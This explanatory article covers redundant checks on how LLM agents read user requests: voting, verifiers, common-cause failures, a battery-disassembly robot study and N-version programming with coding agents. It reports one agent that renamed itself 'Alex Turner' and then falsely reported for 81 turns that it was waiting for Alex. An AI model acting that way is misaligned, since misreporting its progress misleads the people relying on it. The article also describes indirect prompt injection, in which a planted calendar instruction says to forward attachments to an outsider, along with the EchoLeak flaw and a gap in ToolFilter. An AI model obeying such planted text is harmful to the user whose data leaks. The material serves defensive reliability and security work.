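# Redundant and independent checks on how LLM agents interpret user requests

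## How an agent reads a request, and what a second reading can add

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools may send email, edit a calendar or run commands on a computer. Each *tool call* consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email. Before the first call, the model has to work out what the user wants, and in most agents one model does this alone. Redundant and independent checks add a second reading of the request, which can catch a mistake in the first before the agent acts on it, as long as the second reading doesn't repeat the mistake. Engineers have long protected critical machines in a similar way, for example by using three sensors to measure the same quantity.

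Here, a *reading* is a model's interpretation of a request, whether the model states it or only implies it by the action it proposes. An *interpreter* is a model, or one run of a model, that produces a reading. A *checker* is a model or a fixed rule that judges whether a proposed action fits the request, without doing the task itself.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user tells an office assistant: "Cancel my three o'clock and tell Sam." Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an office assistant built the same way would go through these steps:

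1. The software around the model, often called the harness, puts the request into a prompt together with standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model responds with a tool call, here a calendar search for 15:00 today. This call already contains a reading, since the user never said "today".
3. The harness runs the search and appends the result to the prompt: a budget review with Sam Okafor, plus whatever text the entry's description holds.
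4. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt, and the model calls the tool that deletes the meeting.
5. An address book search returns two people, Sam Okafor and a client named Sam Reyes. The model picks one and calls the email tool.
6. The model produces a message for the user ("Done, I've let Sam know") instead of another tool call, and the loop ends.

Nobody reviewed the choice in step 5, and the closing message doesn't show it. The choice also carries over into later prompts. In Codex, as Bolin explains, each new prompt within a turn begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Later turns also include the earlier messages and tool calls, until the history grows too long and Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. So if the user next says "ask him about Thursday instead", the prompt already contains an email to Sam Reyes, and the model takes "him" to mean Reyes.

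The user's original words usually remain in the prompt too, as does the calendar entry that names Okafor, so in principle the model could notice the conflict at any later step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happened in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way into the run. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty belief or plan. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind the problem. These figures show that having the evidence in the prompt is a weak safeguard, but they do not give a general rate of self-correction, because the sample leaves out every run in which an agent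 caught its mistake and went on to succeed, and a language model did the annotating.

Wang and colleagues retell a run that resembles the example of the wrong Sam. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for Alex to reply.

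### Misread, corrupted, injected

A wrong email to Sam Reyes can have three quite different causes, and a second reading that helps with one may be useless for another.

A request is *misread* when the model receives the words intact but interprets them wrongly, for example by choosing Sam the client when the user meant another Sam. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives examples involving money. In one, a user asks an agent to request $30, and the agent proposes the tool that sends money. In another, the agent picks the right tool but fills in the wrong parameters. Some requests also have several plausible interpretations, and the agent silently adopts one when it would be better to ask.

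In a *corrupted* request, the model works from a faulty record, such as a transcript in which the speech recogniser has turned "three" into "two". Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, gave an agent 594 spoken requests, once as correct transcripts and once as the output of each of three speech recognisers. The share of correct actions fell from 82.3% with correct transcripts to between 71.9% and 74.9%. They then made single edits to 210 of the requests. Changing a negation lowered accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, a number by 21.9, a name or other entity by 17.1, and a function word such as "the" by 2.9. Both agents they tested ran on small open models. A stronger model might notice the change from "three" to "two" if the user's calendar has no two o'clock meeting, but if it has one, nothing in the transcript points to the error.

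Recognition errors also tend to affect important words. In the customer-service logs used in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), they occurred mainly in names, order numbers, phone numbers and addresses, and the system sometimes failed to recover even when callers spelled out their names.

The faulty record may be one the agent wrote itself. Many agents store facts for later use, and *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) uses the term memory contamination for cases where an agent stores a false fact and repeatedly retrieves it as a premise. With a false entry saying that "Sam" means Sam Reyes, the agent would send the email to the wrong person months later, even if the model made no new mistake that day. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models rarely invent such entries in normal use but do so more often over hundreds of consecutive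 memory updates.

A command can be corrupted on its way from the model to the tool, even when the model has read the request correctly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell commands from production sessions on Windows. The command tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of those that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. Having more interpreters agree on the right command would not prevent these errors, because the command is altered afterwards.

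An *injected* request comes from a third party. Suppose an outsider sent the invitation for the three o'clock meeting and wrote in its description that whoever cancels must forward the meeting's attachments to a certain address. The model reads that sentence in step 3, as part of a tool result. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it from the user's task. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because the planted sentence and the user's command are in the same prompt, and a model cannot reliably tell which instruction came from whom. Injected instructions can also arrive through tool descriptions, retrieved documents, stored memories, installed add-ons and messages from other agents, according to *ARGUS* (Weng,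 Feng and colleagues, 2026).

Telling the agent to ignore everything except the user's words would close those entrances, but the agent could no longer carry out requests that depend on other information. Weng and colleagues call these requests context-dependent. The request about Sam is one, because the agent needs the calendar to know which meeting to cancel. In the paper's starkest example, a user asks the agent to do what Alice asked in her email, which an agent cannot do if it treats the email purely as data.

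In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have exposed a company's internal emails, spreadsheets and chats. INCIBE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.3. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected, while Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss blamed a design in which agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

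### Three ways to add a reading

The most direct design gives several interpreters the same input. For example, three models receive the request, the calendar entry and the address book, and each proposes an action. Models from different developers differ in training and internal structure, while repeated runs of one model differ only because the model picks its words with some randomness. Either kind of variation can help when an agent picks the wrong Sam, as long as the interpreters do not share the habit that leads to Reyes, such as taking the first match in the address book. Neither helps with a transcript that reads "two", because every interpreter receives the same transcript. The planted sentence in the calendar also reaches all of them, though they may not all obey it.

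Adding agents to a team provides no further reading of the user's request if they all work from a paraphrase of it. In about a fifth of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied from one system, CaptainAgent, a manager agent had given its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents that answered never received the real question.

A checker can be given less input than the agent. It might receive the user's request and the proposed tool call, but not the calendar entry. Both its input and its job then differ from the agent's, so the planted sentence cannot influence it directly, and an email with attachments to an unknown address stands out against a request that mentions only Sam. But without the calendar, the checker cannot know which Sam is attending the meeting, and an email to either would look fine. Attackers can exploit this missing context. Weng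 and colleagues describe a defence called ToolFilter, which derives a list of permitted tools from the user's request. When the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the list includes the payment tool, so a second payment that an attacker has written into the bill also passes. In the Sam example, the list must include the email tool, so an email to an attacker would pass too. A checker that also inspects the recipient has more information, but it can compare the recipient only with what the request specifies.

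The remaining design is to run the same agent again on altered input and compare what it does. The operator might delete the description from the calendar entry, or reword the request, and see whether the tool calls change. Here the model stays the same and only the input differs. Qu and colleagues state a property that fits this design, though they offer it as a requirement for secure agents and not as a test. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the outside data the agent has to read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the decision it reaches. Let δ be any added content that would not change the correct answer. Then the decision should satisfy

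*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where ⊕ means that someone has inserted δ into the data. If the agent forwards attachments with the description present and does not forward them without it, the description caused the forwarding. The trouble lies in deciding what counts as δ. A description may legitimately say that Sam Reyes booked the room and needs to hear about any cancellation, and removing it would then remove the right answer. A model with a settled tendency to pick the wrong Sam will also tend to pick him twice.

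All three designs need a way to decide whether two readings are the same. Two emails to Sam will almost never match word for word. Even for computer commands, Yang and colleagues found that plain text comparison marked 15 of 35 unchanged pairs as changed, so they compared commands by how the receiving program parses them. For the office assistant, a system could compare the meeting's identifier and the recipient's address rather than the wording. If another model has to judge whether two emails mean the same thing, its errors add to those of the system.

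### Outvoting an error and detecting one

With three readings, a system can take a majority vote and carry out whatever most interpreters propose, without anyone stepping in. Or it can treat any disagreement as an alarm and pass the decision to the user or another person, which is called *escalation*. Zhang and Li review precedents for both uses in work on single models. One method samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most common answer. Another, SelfCheckGPT, treats disagreement among sampled texts as a sign that the model has made something up. Voting needs at least three readings, because an agent paired with one checker, or with one repeat run, can detect a conflict but has no majority to resolve it.

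A simple calculation shows how much the two uses differ. Suppose three interpreters each pick the wrong Sam on 10% of requests, and their errors are *independent*, meaning that one interpreter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. There are only two Sams, so all the interpreters that err pick the same wrong one.

- All three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1% of requests.
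- Exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027. Adding the 0.001 above, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of requests.
- At least one is wrong with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1% of requests.

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% without interrupting the user. Escalating every disagreement leaves only the 0.1% of requests on which all three are wrong, assuming the person who decides gets it right, but it interrupts the user on 27.0% of requests. In 90% of those cases, the majority had already picked the right Sam. Most people would accept the majority's choice for a note about a moved meeting. For an email that sends confidential figures to a client, being asked "which Sam?" on about a quarter of requests may be worthwhile.

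If the agent acts on one interpreter's reading and the other two serve as a check that flags any difference, the same numbers give the check's usual error rates. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions or requests that a check blocks or flags. When the acting interpreter picks the right Sam, the probability that at least one of the others disagrees is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The *false negative rate* is the share of harmful or unwanted actions that a check lets through. When the acting interpreter picks the wrong Sam, the email goes out only if both others also pick him, which has a probability of 0.1², or 1%.

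Real checks can do much worse. Zhang and Li's own system prompts a model five times to score how well the available context supports a fact, and stores the fact in memory only if the average score is high enough. They tested it on real conversations with planted false facts, using equal numbers of true and false facts. Their published rates imply that on one set of conversations, the check rejected 42% of the true facts and admitted about 30% of the false ones. The rates for another set imply that it rejected only 7% of the true facts but admitted about 54% of the false ones. Averaging five answers from one model reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that all five share.

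A *silent failure* occurs when all interpreters agree on the same wrong reading, so comparing them does not reveal the error. If the interpreters err independently, this happens in the 0.1% of cases given above. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one fault, such as a shared input or shared training, makes several interpreters fail together, and it can make silent failures far more frequent. Suppose the speech recogniser garbles 5% of requests badly enough to mislead every interpreter, and each interpreter makes enough independent errors to bring its total to 10%. Each interpreter, measured on its own, is then as accurate as before.

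| Where each interpreter's 10% of errors comes from | Majority wrong | All three wrong | At least one wrong | Readings differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| Half from a shared fault | 5.8% | 5.0% | 19.2% | 14.2% |
| Shared fault only | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

With half the errors shared, silent failures are fifty times as common, and the false negative rate of the two-interpreter check rises from 1% to about 50%. Disagreements, which trigger the alarms, fall by almost half, and an operator who watched only their number might mistake this for an improvement. A reading on which all three interpreters agree is also wrong more often, about once in 17 times in the middle row compared with about once in 730 when errors are independent.

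Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, accept that voting can correct individual errors but warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs and produce a consensus that looks reliable. They give the hypothetical example of a fraud-detection system whose five agents all derive from one base model. That model consistently misclassifies a certain phrasing, so all five agents pass the fraudulent transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Using different base models reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since developers train on overlapping data with similar methods. Every favourable number in the table's top row depends on independence, and the cases that follow test how much independence real systems have.

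## Six models reading instructions for a robot team

The example of the two Sams used made-up error rates. *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) measured real ones on a system in which two robot arms take apart electric-vehicle batteries for recycling. An operator types what to remove, and the system works out which parts to take out and in what order, since a battery cell can't come out until the screws holding it are removed. A single model got 76.1% of the removal sequences right. A combination of what the study calls six LLMs, followed by two checks, got 82.4% right.

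The six LLMs are six runs of one model, Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The runs differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the model's random choice of words. A seventh call to the same model performs the first of the two checks. Erdogan and colleagues chose it by testing whether eight open-weight models could follow a strict output format, with five trials each. Qwen3-32B passed all five trials, three models passed two, and four passed none, mostly because they added explanations or ran out of time. A panel of different models would have been hard to assemble from these eight, though the researchers suggest one for future work.

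### From the camera to the removal list

One of the paper's sample requests is "remove the left leafcell". A leafcell is one of five kinds of part the system recognises, along with screws, cables, busbars (metal strips that carry current) and service plugs.

Cameras on the arms first photograph the bench, and the object detector YOLOv8 labels and locates the parts. Software then turns the detections into text, grouping parts that lie on top of one another. In the paper's sample scene, Group 1 is a leafcell at [1.304, 0.877, −0.081] under one screw, whose position the text also gives. Group 2 is another leafcell, under four screws, and Group 3 is a cable. Next, a program rewrites each position [*x*, *y*, *z*] as [−*z*, *x*, *y*, *d*], where *d* = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²) is the distance. This replaces the camera's axes with the operator's, which matters for a word like "left". The first leafcell's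 position becomes [0.081, 1.304, 0.877, 1.574].

All six runs receive this scene text, the operator's request and the same standing prompt. The prompt gives the steps: find the requested parts, add whatever blocks them, and put everything in removal order. Each run must return only the list. If the leafcell in Group 1 is the left one, the correct list is the screw, then the leafcell. The operator didn't mention the screw, so each run has to add it.

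The six lists then go to the verifier, along with everything the runs received. The verifier's prompt describes how to recompute the right answer from the scene, so it is close to a seventh interpreter. It judges each list on format, order, duplicates and whether every part appears in the scene. It must return the first list that meets all the criteria, even if the other five agree on something else, and it may not merge or edit lists. If no list qualifies, it must return nothing.

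The last check on the text is a fixed rule that deletes any entry whose label and position do not appear word for word in the scene text, which removes parts the model made up. The rule has no information about screws or gravity, so only the verifier, a language model, checks the removal order. Motion-planning software later checks for collisions between the arms, but nothing at the planning stage tests whether an arm can reach or grip a part.

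Suppose a run wrongly takes Group 2 to be the left cell and lists its four screws followed by the cell. The order is workable and every entry is in the scene text, so the fixed rule has nothing to delete. Only the verifier could catch the mistake, and it uses the same model that just misinterpreted "left". The rule can also make a plan worse, because it deletes single entries and keeps the rest. If a run gets one digit of a screw's position wrong and the verifier misses it, the rule removes the screw and passes on an instruction to pull out a leafcell that is still screwed down.

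The detector is a possible common cause of failure. If it misses the screw in Group 1, all six runs will list only the leafcell, the verifier will find that list correct, and the fixed rule will pass it. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee against made-up parts holds only relative to what the detector reports.

### Where the gain came from

The researchers photographed 200 real scenes and collected three prompts for each. They ran the 600 prompts three times through each of five pipelines, for a total of 9,000 runs. They counted a full sequence as correct if it matched any acceptable removal order for the scene. They also scored the first entry alone, because the robot would remove that part next.

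| Pipeline | Model calls | Full sequence correct | Next object correct | Mean time | Wrong sequences in 1,800 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 76.1% | 86.6% | 5.6 s | about 430 |
| Three runs + verifier | 4 | 78.7% | 86.3% | 21.9 s | about 383 |
| Three runs + verifier + fixed rule | 4 | 79.6% | 87.1% | 22.2 s | about 367 |
| Six runs + verifier | 7 | 81.6% | 88.8% | 32.5 s | about 331 |
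| Six runs + verifier + fixed rule | 7 | 82.4% | 89.4% | 32.7 s | about 317 |

The complete pipeline gained 6.3 percentage points on full sequences. The fixed rule contributed 0.8 points and added about 0.2 seconds. Going from three runs to six, with the verifier in both cases, contributed 2.9 points. The remaining 2.6 came from adding two runs and the verifier together. The study did not test a pipeline that would separate their effects, such as one run with a verifier or three runs with a majority vote.

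The way the verifier chooses a list makes it hard in any case to separate its contribution from that of the extra runs. A verifier that follows its instructions cannot raise the accuracy of a single run, because it can only pass the list or return nothing. Extra runs alone don't help either, since the pipeline uses the first list unless the verifier rejects it. The gain comes from rejecting a bad list when a later run has produced a better one. Testing a single run followed by the fixed rule would have been informative and taken almost no extra work. Without that test, nobody knows how much of the gain this simpler pipeline would have captured.

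Erdogan and colleagues tested the three-run and six-run pipelines against the single run, and each with and without the fixed rule, but did not test three runs against six. They report every difference they tested as statistically significant. However, the tests treat 1,800 runs as independent when they are 600 prompts repeated three times, so the p-values are probably too small. One of the significant differences is a slight loss in next-object accuracy, from 86.6% to 86.3%, with three runs and a verifier.

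The full pipeline still got about 317 of the 1,800 sequences wrong, or 17.6%. It removed roughly a quarter of the single run's errors, using seven calls and taking nearly six times as long. If the six runs had erred independently, all six would have been wrong on only 0.239⁶ of requests, about 0.02%, and a perfect verifier would have found a correct list for all the others. The measured error rate before the fixed rule was 18.4%. Either the runs tend to fail on the same requests, in which case adding more runs helps little, or the verifier often picks a wrong list when a correct one is available. The paper doesn't report how often the six lists agreed or how often at least one was correct, so its results can't show which problem is larger.

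Qwen3-32B, which ran in compressed form on a single desktop graphics card, is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model would probably score well above 76.1% on its own, leaving fewer errors for the other runs to correct.

### No alarm when the lists differ

The pipeline never compares the six lists. If five contain the leafcell in Group 1 and the sixth contains the leafcell in Group 2, the operator sees one list and isn't told that the lists differ. The closest thing to a warning is the empty output the pipeline returns when no list passes the verifier. The paper doesn't report how often this happens, and an empty output presumably counts as an error, just as a wrong list does. The difference matters to an operator, because an empty output means retrying, while a wrong list may send an arm to the wrong cell.

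Comparing the lists would have taken almost no extra computation, because the system had already generated them and their entries are exact labels and coordinates. A plain text comparison would still raise false alarms when correct lists differ only in order. If the four screws in Group 2 can come off in any order, there are 24 correct ways to list them, so a useful comparison would check which parts are on each list and ignore harmless differences in order. Erdogan and colleagues do propose using agreement to save time, by stopping early when the first few lists match. That would be safe only if matching lists are usually right, which they have not measured.

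An alarm based on repeated runs might also stay silent most of the time. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, built a gate that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The gate asks one model ten times whether the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Across three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step, all ten answers were the same on 74% to 98% of the 432 household instructions used to calibrate the gate. Removal lists can vary more than a choice among four labels, so six lists would probably differ more often than these answers did.

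Derner also found that unanimity is hard to interpret. The penalty for executing an unsafe instruction was twenty times that for asking a needless question, and a gate that used only the vote had to be calibrated for how much weight to give ten identical answers. For two of the six model configurations, it was calibrated so cautiously that it asked about every instruction that all ten answers called clear, and it never executed a clear one. Derner then added an eleventh call, in which the model rates the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk on a scale. This lowered the average penalty per household instruction from 0.37 to 0.28. Neither gate executed any of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The combined gate interrupted more often than simply prompting the model for a decision, and carried out 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the prompt.

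### Seven people at the controls

Erdogan and colleagues also let seven volunteers who had never controlled a robot use the full pipeline. Each typed one request per arm, checked the resulting lists and pressed "Go" if they were right. All 14 requests produced the plan the volunteer wanted. This is encouraging, but 14 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%, so the result doesn't show that the system does better in use than in the larger test.

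The volunteers took an average of 198 seconds to reach "Go". An expert who entered coordinates by hand for three parts averaged 300 seconds over three attempts. The researchers offer this only as context, since the expert did a different task and no volunteer tried the manual method. The volunteers averaged 15 on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that scores workload from 0 to 100. Nobody used the arms with a single-run planner, so we can't attribute the time or the workload score to the six runs.

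The volunteers were also a separate check, and the one least likely to repeat the model's mistakes. An operator knows which leafcell they meant, while the verifier has to infer it from four words. More than one sequence in six was wrong in the larger test, so the six runs and the verifier cannot yet replace the approval step.

### Requests outside the test

Every prompt in the test had to name at least one object in the scene. The most common words were "want" and "remove". General terms such as "all" or "everything" occurred more than 70 times across the 600 prompts, and requests containing them were about the most open-ended in the test. The pipeline can return only a list, an error message or nothing, so it cannot ask the user a question.

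Other robot studies focus on the missing cases. In *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026) wrote 206 instructions for a household robot, including 111 that the robot should not simply carry out. Some are ambiguous ("Go to the chair", in a home with several), some name an object that isn't there, such as a piano, and others combine real things wrongly, such as a refrigerator in a bedroom. The fixed rule in the battery system would delete a piano from a plan, but it would not detect that the model had chosen one of several chairs at random. That second kind of mistake is common. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of whether robotic agents hold back when they should, recorded 964 failures in which the model picked one plausible target without asking, and 430 in which it invented a target.

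The battery test contained no hostile input either. The scene text consists of five possible labels and some numbers, so an outsider can't insert a sentence like the one in the calendar invitation. An attacker would have to manipulate what the camera picks up or type the request. Outsiders can insert instructions into the emails and web pages that other agents read, and the results don't show whether an instruction that misled one run of a model would also mislead the other five.

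Disassembly is also easier to check than most office work because the verifier can recompute much of the right answer from the scene. For example, screws have to come off before the cell they hold. If a user asks an agent to email Sam and the address book lists two Sams, a fixed rule could confirm that the chosen address is in the book, but not that it belongs to the Sam the user meant.

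## Forty-eight coding agents given one specification

The battery study did not establish how often its six runs failed on the same requests. Software engineers have studied that question since the 1970s using whole programs, which are easier to test because researchers can run two programs on a million inputs and count how often both are wrong. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all N versions on every input, and the majority output is used. Each team has to interpret the specification and then write code that implements it. Two teams can fail together because they misread the specification in the same way, or because they read it correctly but made the same coding mistake.

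### Twenty-seven students and an interceptor

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed the method in 1978. It rested on Avižienis's conjecture that teams working independently would rarely leave faults that cause similar errors at the same point. Knight and Leveson tested a precise form of this conjecture, that versions fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers were already relying on a similar assumption. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed enough. Swedish State Railways also used two programs to control signals near Gothenburg, which turned red when the programs disagreed. Both systems responded to disagreement, so they would not have detected a fault that the two programs shared.

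Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write part of a hypothetical missile defence system in Pascal. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It outputs 241 true-or-false values. The students spent an average of about 48 hours each. Every version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran each version on a million more inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 values differed from the output of a well-tested reference program.

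Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on only about 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight versions failed. The common faults appeared in versions by students from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain them.

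Knight and Leveson did not think the specification's wording caused any of the common faults either. They had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which changes the answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the same programs in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They found equivalent errors on the harder parts of the problem, and also quite different errors that caused failures on the same awkward inputs.

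Avižienis and his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed to a NASA experiment whose 20 versions were developed much as the critics recommended. Its results were also inconsistent with the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

### The same specification in 2026

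In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents. They used 23 models across five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and had each model write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. The agents also received 15 worked examples and a ready-made function for comparing numbers, but no hints about algorithms. Of the 69 runs, 48 produced a version that passed 200 random tests. Of the other 21, twelve never delivered the required program, five delivered one that crashed immediately, and only four gave a wrong answer.

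The researchers then ran the 48 versions on a million inputs, and 27 of them never failed. To test independence they used the 1986 method. Let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs on which version *i* fails. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = ∏ (1 − *pᵢ*),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = Σ *pᵢ* ∏ (1 − *pⱼ*), with the product taken over every *j* other than *i*.

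Two or more versions should then fail together on 1,000,000 × (1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁) inputs, or about 115. They failed together on 429, which is 29 standard deviations above the expected number.

One very bad version makes the gap look modest next to the tenfold excess of 1986. That version, a Python program, failed on 10,469 inputs, so its failures would coincide with another version's about 85 times by chance alone. If the 17 Rust versions failed independently, they would have about 5 joint failures, but they had 419. The Pascal and Python versions also had 419 each. The published counts are consistent with 18 versions, spread over all three languages, failing on the same 419 inputs, and two others failing together on another ten.

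### Misreading or slip

The 419 joint failures come from conditions 9 and 14, which test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 6, because a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains all three. But the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13, so a program with this fault reports that they don't fit.

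This does not look like a misreading, because the specification clearly asks whether the points can lie "within or on a circle" of the given radius. In their abstract, Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but in their detailed analysis they class the circle fault as an implementation error, and the wording supports the second view. ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) reports the same mistake in code that students at Syracuse University wrote for this specification. Their code always used the circle through the three points, even for flat triangles, where a smaller circle would contain them. The agents may have learned the shortcut from human code, or the geometry may make it an easy mistake, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

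The diagnosis may also be incomplete. Condition 2 involves the same question about three consecutive points, yet no Rust version failed on it. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) reran a slightly different set of the agents' programs. Two programs that had failed equally often on the original inputs differed by one or two failures on most new sets of inputs, so their faults, though closely related, are probably not identical.

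Conditions 3 and 10 are the one clear case of ambiguity. They ask whether the angle at a point differs from a straight line, π radians, by more than a margin ε. The specification's glossary lets programmers measure the angle in either direction, since the result is the same in exact arithmetic. But the supplied comparison function considers only six digits. If ε is 3 and the angle is 0.141591, the condition holds because the angle is below π − 3, which is 0.141593 to six digits. Measured the other way, the angle is 6.141594 and the limit is π + 3, or 6.141593. Both are 6.14159 to six digits, so the program treats them as equal and the condition fails. Versions written by one Gemini model measured the second way, the reference program measured the first way, and the experiment counted the difference as a failure. Such narrow margins suggest that this fault caused the ten failures that two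 versions share, though Ron and colleagues don't say so.

The remaining faults affected single versions or never made two fail together. Most were slips, such as leaving out a required check that there are enough points. One could well be a misreading of Condition 7, which concerns the distance from "the line joining the first and last" of a series of points. An agent measured the distance to the segment between them instead of to the infinite line. Ron and colleagues call this an implementation error too, but in everyday English a line joining two points is a segment.

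So almost all the joint failures, 419 of 429, come from a shared mistake made after a correct reading. This is somewhat encouraging for using several interpreters on a user's request, but this specification had 20 pages of careful definitions, which requests to an office assistant lack.

### Outvoting the worst version

Ron and colleagues formed every group of three from the 48 versions, 17,296 in all, and had each group vote on the million inputs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a triple. Of the triples, 11,844 (68.48%) never failed, compared with 56.25% of single versions. The worst triple failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 times for the worst single version.

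Outvoting that one Python program accounts for more than four-fifths of the fall in the average. The program failed on about 1% of inputs and had only about a one-in-eight chance of passing the 200-test screen. A screen of 1,000 tests would almost certainly have caught it. Without that program, the average would have fallen only from about 173 to about 123. Voting did so little for the rest because of the circle fault, which accounts for 157 of the 387 failures of the average single version and all 131 failures of the average triple.

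Voting can still help when failures are correlated, because its success depends on how many versions fail on a given input. If a share *s* of all versions fails on that input, a random triple will get it wrong with probability of roughly

3*s*² − 2*s*³,

which is smaller than *s* whenever *s* is below one half. The circle fault affects 18 of 48 versions, so *s* is 37.5% and the vote still fails about 31% of the time. If only one version fails on an input, the vote never does. And if more than half of them fail, voting makes matters worse.

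This is also why voting helped the students' programs more than the agents', even though the students' programs failed together ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. In most of their 1,255 joint failures, only two or three of the 27 versions were wrong.

| | Students, 1986 | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
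| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Mean failures, single version | 702 | 387 |
| Mean failures, vote of three | about 37 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs on average, but a vote of three agents' programs failed more than three times as often as a vote of three students' programs. (The 37 follows from the counts in the 1986 paper and agrees with the rate of 0.00004 that Knight and Leveson give in their reply.)

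An operator who treats any disagreement as an alarm would do better than one who accepts the majority answer. The circle fault makes the majority wrong in 5,406 triples, but in 4,590 of these the third version is right, so the disagreement would raise an alarm. In the other 816, fewer than 5% of all triples, all three versions have the fault and the error would go undetected. Alarms would also be rare here, since most versions fail on fewer than one input in a thousand, whereas the three interpreters in the example of the two Sams disagreed on more than a quarter of requests.

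### Varying the model, the language or the prompt

Ron and colleagues ran each combination of harness, model and language only once, on a single problem, so they could not measure well which kind of variety helps. In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues measured this on 224 contest-style programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models each wrote five programs for every combination of five programming languages and three prompts, or 900 programs per problem. The prompts were a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed a basic screen of three tests, then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem and simulated votes among three or five of them.

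A raw gain from voting is hard to interpret, because excellent programs leave little room for improvement. The researchers therefore define *redundancy effectiveness* as the share of the possible gain that voting delivers:

effectiveness = (*R*vote − *R*single) / (*R*indep − *R*single).

Each *R* is a reliability, the probability of passing every test for a problem. *R*single is the average reliability of the individual programs in a group, and *R*vote is the group's reliability under majority vote. *R*indep is what the reliability under majority vote would be if the programs failed independently. To calculate it, the researchers use each program's failure rate to find the probability that a majority passes one test, then multiply these probabilities across all the tests. A value of 1 means that voting improves reliability as much as it would if failures were independent, and 0 means that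 voting doesn't improve it.

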